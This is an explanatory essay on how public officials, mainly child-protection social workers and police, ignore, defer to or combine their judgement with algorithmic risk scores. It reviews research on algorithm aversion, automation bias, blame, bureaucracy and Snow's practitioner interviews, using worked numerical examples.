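# How public officials use algorithmic decision tools: ignoring them, deferring to them, or combining them with judgement

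## What the tools do and three ways officials use them

Algorithmic decision tools are software that gives a public official a score, a flag, a recommendation or a draft for a case and leaves the formal decision with the official. Public bodies use them in policing, welfare, criminal justice, immigration and education. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) noted in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that the software mostly serves as an aid and a person still decides, especially in high-stakes work. The official can ignore the tool, defer to it, or combine its output with their own judgement. Psychologists have studied ignoring a tool as algorithm aversion and deferring to it as automation bias, mostly with students, pilots and paid online volunteers. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, proposed the word "artificing" for combining a tool's output with judgement.

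Most of the officials concerned are street-level bureaucrats, political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees, such as social workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have some freedom in deciding their cases. This freedom is called discretion. For example, the rules may allow a social worker either to open an investigation or to close the file on the same facts. According to Snow, Lipsky held that these officials cope with hard decisions by relying on intuition, simplifying, and turning tasks into routines. Agencies want the tools to inform this discretion, but some public administration scholars fear that the tools will narrow or replace it.

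### From a phone call to a decision

Suppose a primary-school teacher phones a child-protection hotline about a seven-year-old who has come to school hungry for two weeks and has begun to flinch when adults raise their voices. Joan, the social worker who answers, writes down the account, opens the family's old case notes, and may ring the mother or the family doctor. She has little time to decide whether to send someone to investigate or screen the call out. In *Human vs Machine*, a post for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Snow writes that social workers on similar teams in London told her they had to get through ten to fifteen cases a day.

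Before deciding, Joan runs the tool, which searches the agency's records for everyone named in the referral. It puts what it finds (earlier referrals, benefit claims, spells in jail) through a formula and returns a number from 1 to 20. For this family the number is 17. Joan reads it alongside the teacher's account and her own notes, then records a decision, which may or may not agree with the number.

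A score of 17 places the family on a scale of estimated risk but doesn't recommend an action. The score becomes a recommendation when someone sets a threshold, such as 15, and the screen shows "investigate" for any score at or above it. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many needless visits the agency will accept for each endangered child it finds. Whether the tool shows a score or a recommendation also affects what counts as an override, meaning a decision that departs from what the tool recommends. If the screen shows "investigate" and Joan decides not to, the log clearly shows an override, but if the screen shows only 17, whether she overrode the tool depends on the threshold the reader of the log applies.

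In a rule-based tool, people write the formula. For example, three earlier referrals add two points and a child under five adds one, and the software applies these rules to every family. For a tool learned from data, developers collect thousands of old cases, pick an outcome to predict (such as removal of the child from home within two years), and use a program to work out how strongly each entry in the records is associated with that outcome. Joan could check a rule-based score by hand, but usually not a learned one. Snow adds that learned tools do worse on rare events and unusual combinations of circumstances, because developers have fewer past examples to train them on. Neither kind of tool counts the flinch unless somebody has typed it into a field that the formula uses.

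### Why agencies bought them

One reason was inconsistency between officials. Given the same file, one social worker may investigate and another may close the case, while a formula at least treats identical entries the same way. In policing, people also hoped the tools would be neutral. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recall that American advocates of predictive policing offered it as an answer to racially discriminatory patrols. Critics have since found bias in predictive systems too.

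The other reason was a long record of research on prediction, summarised in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human forecasters on questions such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas performed better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. The formulas outperformed the people by 10% on average, and did better far more often than they did worse.

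Most such studies, as Snow points out, compared a professional working alone with a formula working alone, but Joan sees the formula's output and then decides herself. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores child-welfare calls in a Pennsylvania county, intended it to be used this way and wrote that such tools "cannot and should not replace sound clinical judgment". So agencies bought formulas to assist people, although their good evidence was about replacing people with formulas. The outcome then depends on how people use the formulas.

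### Turning away from the tool

Algorithm aversion means ignoring or discounting a tool's advice even when that advice would improve the decision. Dietvorst and colleagues tested one possible cause, seeing a tool make mistakes, in five studies with about 2,400 participants.

In the basic version, participants played a university admissions officer. They used application data from real past business students to guess each student's eventual percentile in the class. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made forecasts. The experimenters randomly divided participants into four groups. Over 15 practice applicants, one group saw the model's results, another saw the results of their own forecasts, a third saw both, and a control group skipped the practice. Participants then had to choose either the model's forecasts or their own for all ten of the next applicants, and would earn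 a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Two of the studies replaced the students with American states, ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and another replaced the participant's own forecasts with a stranger's.

The model was more accurate than people every time. Their average error was 15 to 29% larger in the admissions task and 90 to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied the practice round, participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model beat the human. Even they were less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study that difference could have been chance. Confidence in the model fell in all four studies after participants saw its results, while confidence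 in the human forecaster fell in only one. This may be partly because participants expected too much of the model. In the larger airline study, those without practice expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it placed 6.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got what looks like the opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

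weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first guess towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 140 pounds, hears 160 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5; zero means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it fully. Everyone in an experiment received identical advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When participants guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 if it was labelled as other people's. For forecasts of song rankings the figures were 0.37 and 0.21, and for guesses about romantic attraction 0.38 and 0.26. On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected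 participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues never showed their participants an algorithm's errors, and they point out that Dietvorst's participants, too, either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw results. People's choices also depend on whose estimate is the alternative. When Logg and colleagues ran the airline task without a practice round, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% bet on it over their own. Experience matters as well. Seventy professionals in American national security gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms, and with algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than a lay sample that had listened to it.

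Joan has years of practice, weighs the tool against her own judgement, and will hear about at least some of its failures. On this evidence, she is more likely to be averse to the tool than a volunteer guessing weights is to an algorithm. The subject matter may increase her aversion, since Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) report that consumers hesitate to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. But participants in the 2015 studies had to make an all-or-nothing bet before seeing any of the forecasts that would count, whereas Joan sees the score for each family and can then decide whether to use it.

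Algorithm appreciation is not the same as over-trust, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc group them together. In the photograph task, the advice was one pound off the true weight, but participants moved less than halfway towards it.

### Following it too far

Automation bias is following a tool against contrary evidence (an error of commission) or failing to act because the tool gave no prompt (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Joan would make an error of commission if she closed a case because of a low score after the teacher had described bruises. She would make an error of omission if she never looked at a family because no alert had come up.

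*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment of the same design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never would. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed 6, and gave a false instruction on 6. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the 6 false instructions, and only one student resisted them all.

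Professionals can make the same error. Pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire warning after being reminded that five other indicators would show a real fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut the engine down, though they said afterwards that such a warning alone would not be enough to rely on.

Over all 100 events in the NASA report, students with the aid got an average of 88.67 right, and those without it got 83.68. The aided students got about six fewer right than the unaided students on the twelve events where the aid was wrong or absent, and about eleven more on the other 88. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of all 100.

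Trust in the machine alone does not explain the errors well, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94% for both announcements and instructions. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about causes, and therefore about remedies such as training. In Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify every message made a difference. Explaining the two types of error to participants beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 but did not reduce omission errors.

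It is unclear how much of this applies to a child-protection office. In the flight task the gauges were always right, so deferring to the aid when it contradicted them was always a mistake. Joan has no such gauge. A worried teacher or an incomplete case file can also be wrong, and when they disagree with the score, the score may be right.

### Why the share of advice followed is a poor measure

Snow uses "artificing" to mean reaching a decision by combining a tool's output with one's own judgement. The official may draw on trained intuition (expert artificing) or on prejudice and mental shortcuts (biased artificing). Snow found both among the 13 practitioners she interviewed.

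An agency can easily count how often its staff follow a tool, but it learns very little from the count about how they use it. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Maureen never overrides it, so she makes 80 right decisions. Colin and Joan each override it 20 times. Colin picks his 20 cases at random, so he overturns about 16 correct outputs and corrects about 4 errors, which leaves him with about 80 − 16 + 4 = 68 right decisions. Joan is good at spotting the tool's errors. She overturns 6 correct outputs and corrects 14 errors, so she makes 80 − 6 + 14 = 88 right decisions.

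| Official | Advice followed | Tool errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 80 | 14 | 6 | 88 |
| Colin | 80 | about 4 | about 16 | about 68 |
| Maureen | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Joan and Colin follow the same share of the advice, but Joan makes 20 more right decisions. With yes-or-no decisions, overriding the tool improves results only if more than half of the overrides correct errors. Joan's do so in 14 of 20 cases and Colin's in about 4 of 20. The better the tool, the harder this becomes. If it were right in 95 of 100 cases, there would be only 5 errors to find, and an official who overrode it 20 times would make at most 85 right decisions, ten fewer than Maureen would make by never overriding it.

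Researchers argue for measuring appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Joan comes closest, though she misses 6 of the tool's errors. She and the tool achieve complementarity if they decide better together than either would alone. Whether they do depends on her score without the tool, which the table doesn't give. The tool helps her if she would get 75 right unaided, but she would do better without it if she would get 90. The aided students in the flight simulator ended up close to Maureen, since their aid was right on 88 events and they got 88.67.

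An agency can fill in the column for advice followed from its log. To fill in the other columns, it needs to know the right answer in every case, which it may never learn for a call that Joan screens out. The totals also count all mistakes equally. If Joan's 14 corrections spared families a needless visit but her 6 spoiled cases left children in danger, few agencies would prefer her total of 88 to Maureen's 80.

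## Theories of why officials follow or depart from a tool

Theories of why officials follow or override a tool start from how officials decided before they had one. In 1947 Herbert Simon, an American scholar of administration, argued that officials are "boundedly rational". They cannot examine every option or collect every fact, so they "satisfice", which means they analyse the facts they can get in the time they have, then use intuition to reach a decision that is good enough but not necessarily the best. Joan satisfices when she rings the family doctor, gets no answer, and decides anyway. To find the best decision, she would have to wait for the doctor, visit the school and compare the family with hundreds of others, while the rest of the day's calls went unanswered.

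According to Snow, agencies introduced tools partly to reduce this reliance on intuition, since software can take account of hundreds of factors and Simon thought a person could manage only a few. But Joan has the same calls and the same few minutes as before, and she still has to use her own judgement. Snow therefore treats artificing as satisficing that continues after a tool arrives. Joan still settles for a good-enough decision, but the facts she starts from now include a score.

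Simon's idea also suggests why some officials might defer to a tool. An official with twelve calls left may see the score as a good enough answer, and accepting it takes almost no time.

### Intuition as expertise and as bias

Whether artificing improves decisions depends on how good the official's intuition is, and psychologists disagree about that. Researchers in naturalistic decision-making study experienced people at work, first chess masters and later fire commanders. They argue that these people can act well without working through every contingency because they have learned patterns over a career and recognise the case in front of them as one they know. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, study mental shortcuts (heuristics), which often give reasonable answers but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors.

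Naturalistic researchers tend to distrust algorithms, while heuristics-and-biases researchers tend to recommend replacing informal judgement with them wherever possible. Both schools accept that intuition is sometimes expert and sometimes biased, but they disagree about which is more common.

Snow's framework distinguishes expert artificing from biased artificing. In an earlier essay, Snow invents Molly, a London social worker, who takes a call about a child who has missed a week of school. The tool rates the child low-risk, but the mother sounds wildly erratic on the phone. Molly, who has worked with families for twenty years, suspects acute psychosis and escalates the case. This is expert artificing, used on a rare kind of case that tools handle badly. In another call, a neighbour reports shouting, slammed doors and crying children, and the tool again says low risk. Molly escalates because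 she heard that morning about a child who died after somebody dismissed reports of shouting parents. Snow classes this as biased artificing because she is basing her decision on one vivid memory.

Molly's reasons don't clearly distinguish the two decisions. She can think of only a few parents in twenty years who seemed so unstable, so her expert judgement also rests on a handful of remembered cases. The death she heard about is evidence too, though a single case is very little. In the later article, Snow accepts that officials who grow more cautious after a recent mistake may be updating their beliefs rationally. Whether they are depends largely on how much more cautious they become.

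Feedback may matter more than years of service. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the fire is going out, and so learns which patterns to trust. Joan may never find out what happened to a child after she screened out a call about them, so she could answer calls for twenty years and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Adding judgement to a score

Probability theory gives a standard for how far new evidence should move someone:

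posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The prior odds describe the risk before the new evidence, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more often it appears when a child is in danger than when a child is safe.

Suppose that Joan's score of 17 means a 14% risk. The teacher then makes a specific allegation that appears in no record, and such allegations are five times as common when the child is in danger. The risk rises to about 45%. Of 1,000 families with this score, 140 have a child in danger and 860 don't. If half of the 140 and a tenth of the 860 face such an allegation, that is 70 families and 86 families. Of those 156 families, 70, or about 45%, have a child in danger.

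Suppose Joan also notices earlier referrals in the case notes. She correctly believes that a history like this triples the odds, so she multiplies by 3 and raises her estimate from 45% to about 71%. But the tool had already used those referrals. Without them, its score would have meant a risk of only about 5%, and tripling those odds gives 14%. Joan has counted the history twice, and her estimate should have stayed at 45%.

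Double counting can also make a family look too safe. Suppose another family's score means a 14% risk and already includes a clean record, which cut the odds by two-thirds. If Joan hears the same kind of allegation about this family and counts the clean record again, she arrives at about 21% instead of 45%. If she instead wrongly assumed that the tool had already used the teacher's allegation, she would make a different mistake and leave the risk at 14%.

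So Joan can't combine her judgement with the score properly unless she knows what went into it. Snow met practitioners who wrongly believed that the AI tools left out case notes. Anyone who believes this and still uses the score is likely to count the notes twice. Even a full list of inputs may not be enough, because the ratio of 5 is right only if the allegation is independent of the information the tool used. If the teacher became suspicious because the school knew about the earlier referrals, the right ratio is lower, and Joan can't easily tell by how much.

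Few people multiply odds in their heads. Many would average their own estimate and the tool's, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose that the typical call carries a 5% risk. Joan knows about the allegation but not the history, and she estimates 21%. The tool has the history but not the allegation, and it gives 14%. The average of the two estimates is about 18%, but the right answer is 45%, higher than both, because Joan and the tool have separate reasons for concern. If Joan moved from 21% to 45% after seeing a score that meant 14%, she would have used the advice perfectly, yet the measure that Logg and colleagues used would give her a weight on advice of about −3, as if she had moved away from the advice.

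In Molly's second case, if her agency receives hundreds of reports of shouting, one death should barely change the likelihood ratio she attaches to them. Bias is the better explanation if she goes from thinking such a call is almost certainly harmless to thinking it is probably dangerous.

### Following a tool to avoid blame

Joan's mistakes so far come from misreading evidence. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who reads the evidence correctly and still follows the tool too often. In the model, a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. A judge who releases a defendant the tool recommended jailing may be in serious trouble if the defendant commits a crime. The same mistake is easier to defend if the tool had recommended release.

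McLaughlin and Spiess give an institutional and a psychological reason why officials may follow a recommendation. Overriding it may trigger an audit or public backlash. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they judge both against a reference point. If the recommendation sets that point, a bad result after an override feels like a loss that the official caused.

Suppose that an investigation carries a loss of 1 whatever it finds, and that failing to investigate a child in danger carries a loss of 10. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss from closing the case is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as the loss from investigating, so Joan should investigate whenever the risk is above 10%. Now suppose that the screen shows "investigate", and that Joan would suffer a further loss of 10 if she closed the case and missed harm, because an inquiry would ask why she ignored the flag.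 Her expected loss from closing the case doubles, so her threshold falls to 5%.

Suppose Joan puts a family's risk at 7% after considering everything, including the flag. The agency would prefer that she close the case, because a visit costs 1 and prevents an expected harm of only 0.7. Joan visits anyway, because closing the case would mean an expected loss of 1.4 for her.

McLaughlin and Spiess charge for an investigation only when it turns out to be needless, so their thresholds differ slightly:

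threshold after a flag = needless visit ÷ (needless visit + missed harm + extra blame)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%, without the extra blame and 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, with it. Blame can also make an official too lax. If the screen shows "close" and blame for a needless visit against that advice adds 1 to Joan's loss, her threshold rises to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. She would then close cases with a 12% risk, which the agency wants her to investigate.

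A recommendation therefore improves Joan's decisions by giving her information, but makes them worse by moving her threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation she interprets correctly can make her decisions worse on average only because of the extra blame. For example, a tool that flags families using only what Joan already knows would give her no new information but would still lower her threshold from 10% to 5%.

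How much harm this does depends on the work. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the official and the tool each have one number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. With errors weighted as above, and no harm counted for needed visits, Joan's errors without the tool would do as much harm as about 455 needless visits per 1,000 cases. The tool alone would do equally badly. A well-designed recommendation would cut this to 227, and the extra blame would raise it only to 230, still about half the harm done without the tool. Blame can do much more harm when both she and the tool have weak evidence, because her wish to agree with the tool then decides the case. If she were certain of the answer, blame would make no difference.

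The same example shows that the best advice from a tool can differ from the decision it should make alone. If the tool decided alone, it should order an investigation of any family whose risk, based on the tool's evidence, was above 9.1%. If it only advises Joan, it should flag only families above 50%, even if she doesn't fear blame, because she can use her own evidence to pick out many of the others that need investigating. When officials fear blame for overriding a flag, McLaughlin and Spiess recommend flagging even fewer cases. They also suggest having the tool output "don't know", or withholding the score, when its prediction is uncertain, so that Joan can act on her own evidence without defying a recommendation.

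These results come from a model in which Joan knows exactly how the tool's information relates to her own, so she never counts the family's history twice. A real official might count it twice and also fear blame.

### When the organisation removes the choice

All these explanations assume that the official has a real choice. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe Dutch agencies that gradually removed that choice.

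Officials who awarded student grants in the Netherlands once had great freedom. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But a computer can fill in a standard letter only if someone has sorted the decisions into standard types, and officials can sort them consistently only if they collect the same information about everyone. So each time the agency automated a step, it had to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. From 1986, staff typed in students' forms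 and the computer made the decision. A person considered an application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves.

Bovens and Zouridis call the original agency a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases through a computer that largely determines the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles an individual case unless the citizen complains or objects. Dutch traffic enforcement changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing, but the new law forbids this.

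On this theory, the grants officer of the early 1980s accepted the computer's proposals because the law, the forms and the workflow left him little else to do. Whether he trusted the computer hardly mattered. Discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into software and had to decide what its vague terms meant. For example, they interpreted the rules on students' travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. The person who chooses 15 as the threshold for "investigate" on Joan's screen has the same kind of power. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that data professionals in the Dutch police exercise discretion.

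Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Programmers can easily translate if/then rules into code, but not a law that lists interests for an official to weigh. Joan's work is much closer to weighing interests, so the theory gives less reason to expect software to replace her.

It may still help explain her mistakes. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system supported only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three. This finding is a problem for designers who hope that officials will fill the gaps in a tool.

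Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, argue that discretion arises wherever the rules of an algorithmic system leave uncertainty. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French industrial monopoly whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained a power that managers couldn't control. In Joan's office, someone might exercise discretion when deciding how to enter a flinch on a form that has no box for it. Bovens and Zouridis would look for discretion among the designers instead, though it could well exist in both places.

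### Cage or colleague

Bovens and Zouridis left open whether policing would change in the same way. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) compared the police in Berlin and Amsterdam, which used similar software to predict where crime was likely. They interviewed staff at several levels and read policy documents. Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises their findings.

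The Berlin tool, KrimPro, divides the city into about 4,500 squares, each 400 metres across, and estimates the risk of burglary in every square each day. A high-risk square keeps that label for three days. Local police units receive the results as a colour-coded PDF map. Staff in these units had no training in the system and saw it as a black box, yet they described strong pressure to follow it, and their superiors monitored compliance.

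Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System also produces a map, with yellow, orange and red areas for small, moderate and large increases in risk. Users can choose which crimes it shows. Most of the force never sees the map. Intelligence specialists read it, add their own knowledge and experience, and use the result in weekly reports and daily briefings for officers on the street. The organisation insists that they use the system but does not check how closely they follow it. Most interviewees thought it could help them, although a minority of the specialists saw no added value in it.

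Meijer and his colleagues call the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage", in which the tool strengthens existing control from above, and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague", in which it strengthens professional judgement. They attribute the difference to administrative culture. Berlin's police saw legitimacy in a rational organisation supported by algorithms, while Amsterdam's saw it in the quality of officers' professional work. *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021) uses the Berlin case to define an "algocracy", which automates professionals' work. It contrasts this with an "infocracy", which uses technology to improve a bureaucracy that already worked like a machine. The Dutch grants agency seems closer to an infocracy, at least after 1986.

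The comparison is good evidence that similar software doesn't force agencies to work the same way, but weaker evidence that culture explains the difference. Berlin's staff had no training and received a fixed map, while Amsterdam had experienced specialists who could adjust theirs and who acted as intermediaries between the tool and the patrols. An agency could change any of these conditions without changing its culture, and two cities are too few to separate the causes. Interviews also show how much pressure staff felt, but not how often patrols went to the areas marked on the map.

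### How to tell the theories apart

Several of the theories can explain the same decision. If Joan investigates a flagged family, she may have counted the history twice, feared an inquiry, run out of time, or had a manager who checks that staff obey flags. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to study situations where the theories predict different decisions.

| Theory | What it predicts that the others do not |
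|---|---|
| Satisficing | Officials lean on the score more when the queue is long, even if the cases and penalties stay the same. |
| Naturalistic decision-making | Experienced officials' overrides are right more often than novices', especially in unusual cases they have learned to recognise. |
| Heuristics and biases | After a shocking case, officials override low scores in cases that resemble it, by more than the evidence justifies. |
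| Combining evidence | Officials who learn what the score contains stop adjusting for facts already in it, but still adjust for new ones. |
| Blame for overrides | If the penalty for overriding falls, officials make different decisions while their risk estimates stay the same. |
| System-level bureaucracy | As an agency standardises its procedures, caseworkers' views of the tool matter less and designers' choices matter more. |
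| Crozier's account | Tighter rules push discretion to the points they cannot settle, such as how to enter an unusual fact. |
| Cage and colleague | The same tool, moved to an agency with a different culture, produces a different pattern of use. |

Asking Joan to estimate the risk before she decides would help explain her decision. If she says 71% where the evidence supports 45%, she has probably counted some of the evidence twice. If she says 7% and investigates anyway, fear of blame is a more likely explanation. Recording when each official first sees the score would help test whether time pressure plays a part, since someone who uses the score as a shortcut may never form their own estimate.

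The effect of a child's death in the news is harder to interpret, because officials remember the case vividly and also expect more blame for their next mistake. Fear of blame should make Joan more cautious with every call, or at least every flagged one, whereas recall bias should mainly affect calls that resemble the one in the news.

How to reduce deference also depends on why officials defer. Snow proposes training staff in the tool's limitations and encouraging them to rely on their own expertise as well. That could help an official who thinks too highly of the tool, but it would do little for one who already believes the tool is wrong and follows it because she expects to be blamed for overriding it.

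## Interviews and observation in the workplace

Researchers can study why officials follow or override a tool by interviewing them or watching them at work. Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services for about an hour each, eight by phone or video link and five in person. The practitioners worked at four sites and talked about three tools.

The first tool was a rule-based dashboard in a British local authority. It flagged children whose records met set criteria, using data such as school attendance and free school meals. The second was a machine-learning tool in an American county, where intake teams looked at its risk scores in weekly meetings about which cases to investigate. The third, also based on machine learning, gave British practitioners a two-page brief on a family, with a summary of the risks, a chronology and guidance on how to intervene. Two of the four sites had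 this tool. None of the tools had been in place for much more than a year.

In each interview, the practitioners talked through what they would do in three short, realistic cases (vignettes). In one, the tool rates a child high-risk, but the practitioner has met the child and seen nothing to worry about. In another, the tool rates a boy low-risk apart from some concern about his school attendance. But the week before, the agency closed an almost identical case in which the child turned out to be suffering abuse.

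Snow classed practitioners as artificing if they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of the tool, as averse if they said it had no effect on their decisions, and as showing automation bias if they described relying on it entirely. Nine were artificing, five were averse and one showed automation bias. These counts include two people twice, one who was both artificing and averse, and another who was artificing but also showed automation bias.

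### What people did when they were artificing

Two users of the dashboard relied on it to decide which children to look at first. One knew its data were out of date, so she sent partner organisations the names of her priority children two weeks before they met, which gave them time to collect current information. Other practitioners used a tool as a reason to start a conversation earlier. One compared it to the advice of an experienced colleague.

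Many described taking a second look. A member of the American team said that a score of 20 on a case they had decided not to pursue would make them reread the file, though it might not change their mind. A British practitioner said that people who have been in social work for a long time build up a high tolerance for neglect, and that with a tool "it's no longer just your view".

An agency's log would not record most of this. If Joan reopens a file because of a score of 20, reads it again and still closes the case, the log shows an override, just as it would if she had never looked at the score.

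Seven of the nine people who were artificing also showed signs of bias in the vignettes. Most often, they said they would treat the low-risk boy with more caution because of the previous week's mistake. Snow interpreted this as recall bias rather than reasonable updating because some of them described themselves as "worried" or "overly sensitive".

Others would have treated the boy as high-risk because they believed that poor attendance goes with bad outcomes. Snow calls this confirmation bias, which means looking only for evidence that supports what you already think. One, a specialist in domestic abuse, said that attendance was one of the factors associated with such abuse, which sounds more like expertise than prejudice. Her mistake, if she made one, was probably double counting, because the dashboard she used already took attendance into account.

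### Five conditions

Snow then found five conditions that were common among people who were artificing. The averse practitioners tended to show the opposite of each.

**Understanding of the tool.** People who were artificing could name many of their tool's data sources and, if the tool was a learned one, say what it predicted. When asked how the tool produced its score, an averse member of the American team replied, "I have no clue". She also thought that it used only old data that never changed, although the data changed regularly, and she didn't want to base a decision on the past alone.

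Practitioners viewed human judgement differently. One American practitioner said that when the same family comes up repeatedly, staff start to assume they can screen it out, and that the algorithm's score was a reminder to ask whether they were biased. A British practitioner who was averse to algorithmic tools put more faith in home visits, where a social worker can see whether there is food in the fridge and whether the carpet is sticky.

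A practitioner waiting for the two-page brief expected it to help him "do a better job", while a user averse to the dashboard doubted that anyone would miss it.

**A chance to modify the tool.** Two people who used the same dashboard knew that its data were out of date. One complained repeatedly, saw nothing change, and ignored the tool. The other, the practitioner who sent out her list two weeks early, joined a pilot project to improve the data and kept using the tool. Neither could change a flag herself, so "modify" here mostly means giving feedback that somebody acts on.

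An American practitioner could look at a family's history and predict that the tool would give it a very high score, and was usually right. A colleague had mixed feelings about the tool because it had given some families high scores that made no sense to her.

Training did not seem to explain who understood a tool, since practitioners who had received the same training on the same tool had very different knowledge of it. Years of service didn't explain the differences in use either. Of the two people with less than five years' experience, one was artificing and one was averse. All three people with five to ten years showed some artificing, and so did five of the eight with more than ten. Earlier researchers had found that novices defer more than experts, and two near-novices are too few to refute that finding.

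### How far the interviews can be trusted

Five of the 13 practitioners were not using the tool they talked about. Snow labels her quotations by site and interview, which makes it possible to count the groups at each site:

| Site | People | In everyday use | Artificing | Averse | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, UK | 4 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk score, US | 4 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
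| Brief, first UK site | 2 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brief, second UK site | 3 | No | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All sites | 13 | | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Four of the nine people classed as artificing were therefore describing what they would do. At the first site with the brief, staff were free to use it or not, and neither of the two interviewed did. Both were ignoring the tool in practice, but one was classed as artificing because of how they talked about it. At the second site, the launch was late. The three people interviewed there had been trained and belonged to a group of "champions" who gave feedback on the tool, so they could influence it and were probably keener on it than their colleagues. Among the eight people who used a tool, five were artificing, three were averse and one was deferring. Artificing is still the most common pattern, but by only two people.

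The five conditions also have a circularity problem, since Snow judged both how people used the tool and what they thought of it from the same conversation. Someone who says a tool changed their decision will almost certainly say it has value, so the third condition nearly repeats the definition of artificing. The first condition is more independent, because an interviewer can check what people say about a tool against the facts. But people who use a tool every week also learn how it works, so understanding may be a result of use as well as a cause.

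The two dashboard users are the best evidence for the fourth condition, since they had the same tool and the same complaint. But only the user who gave up on the dashboard had once gone to a school to discuss a child it had flagged as high-risk and learned there that the child had died. That could have put her off the tool even if somebody had answered her complaints. Experiments can isolate this cause better, and Snow cites some by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it slightly.

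Snow regards the fifth condition as a form of confirmation bias, not a sound reason to use a tool. A score that always matches Joan's judgement can't correct her mistakes. But a practitioner who can predict the score may understand the tool well, and a score that makes no sense to them is sometimes wrong. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked the scores against what happened to the families.

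For the same reason, it is hard to say how many of the five averse practitioners were making a mistake. One said she would phone the school about a child's attendance even if the tool showed it was 100%. She may have been rejecting good information, or sensibly checking a record with the people who keep it.

The single case of deference is just as uncertain. A dashboard user said early in her interview that even five flags wouldn't guide her decision. Later, responding to the vignette in which she had met the child and had no worries, she said that with five flags she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that she was being cautious about risk more than trusting the tool. Closing a case against one's own judgement because of a low score would be clearer evidence of deference, but no practitioner described doing that.

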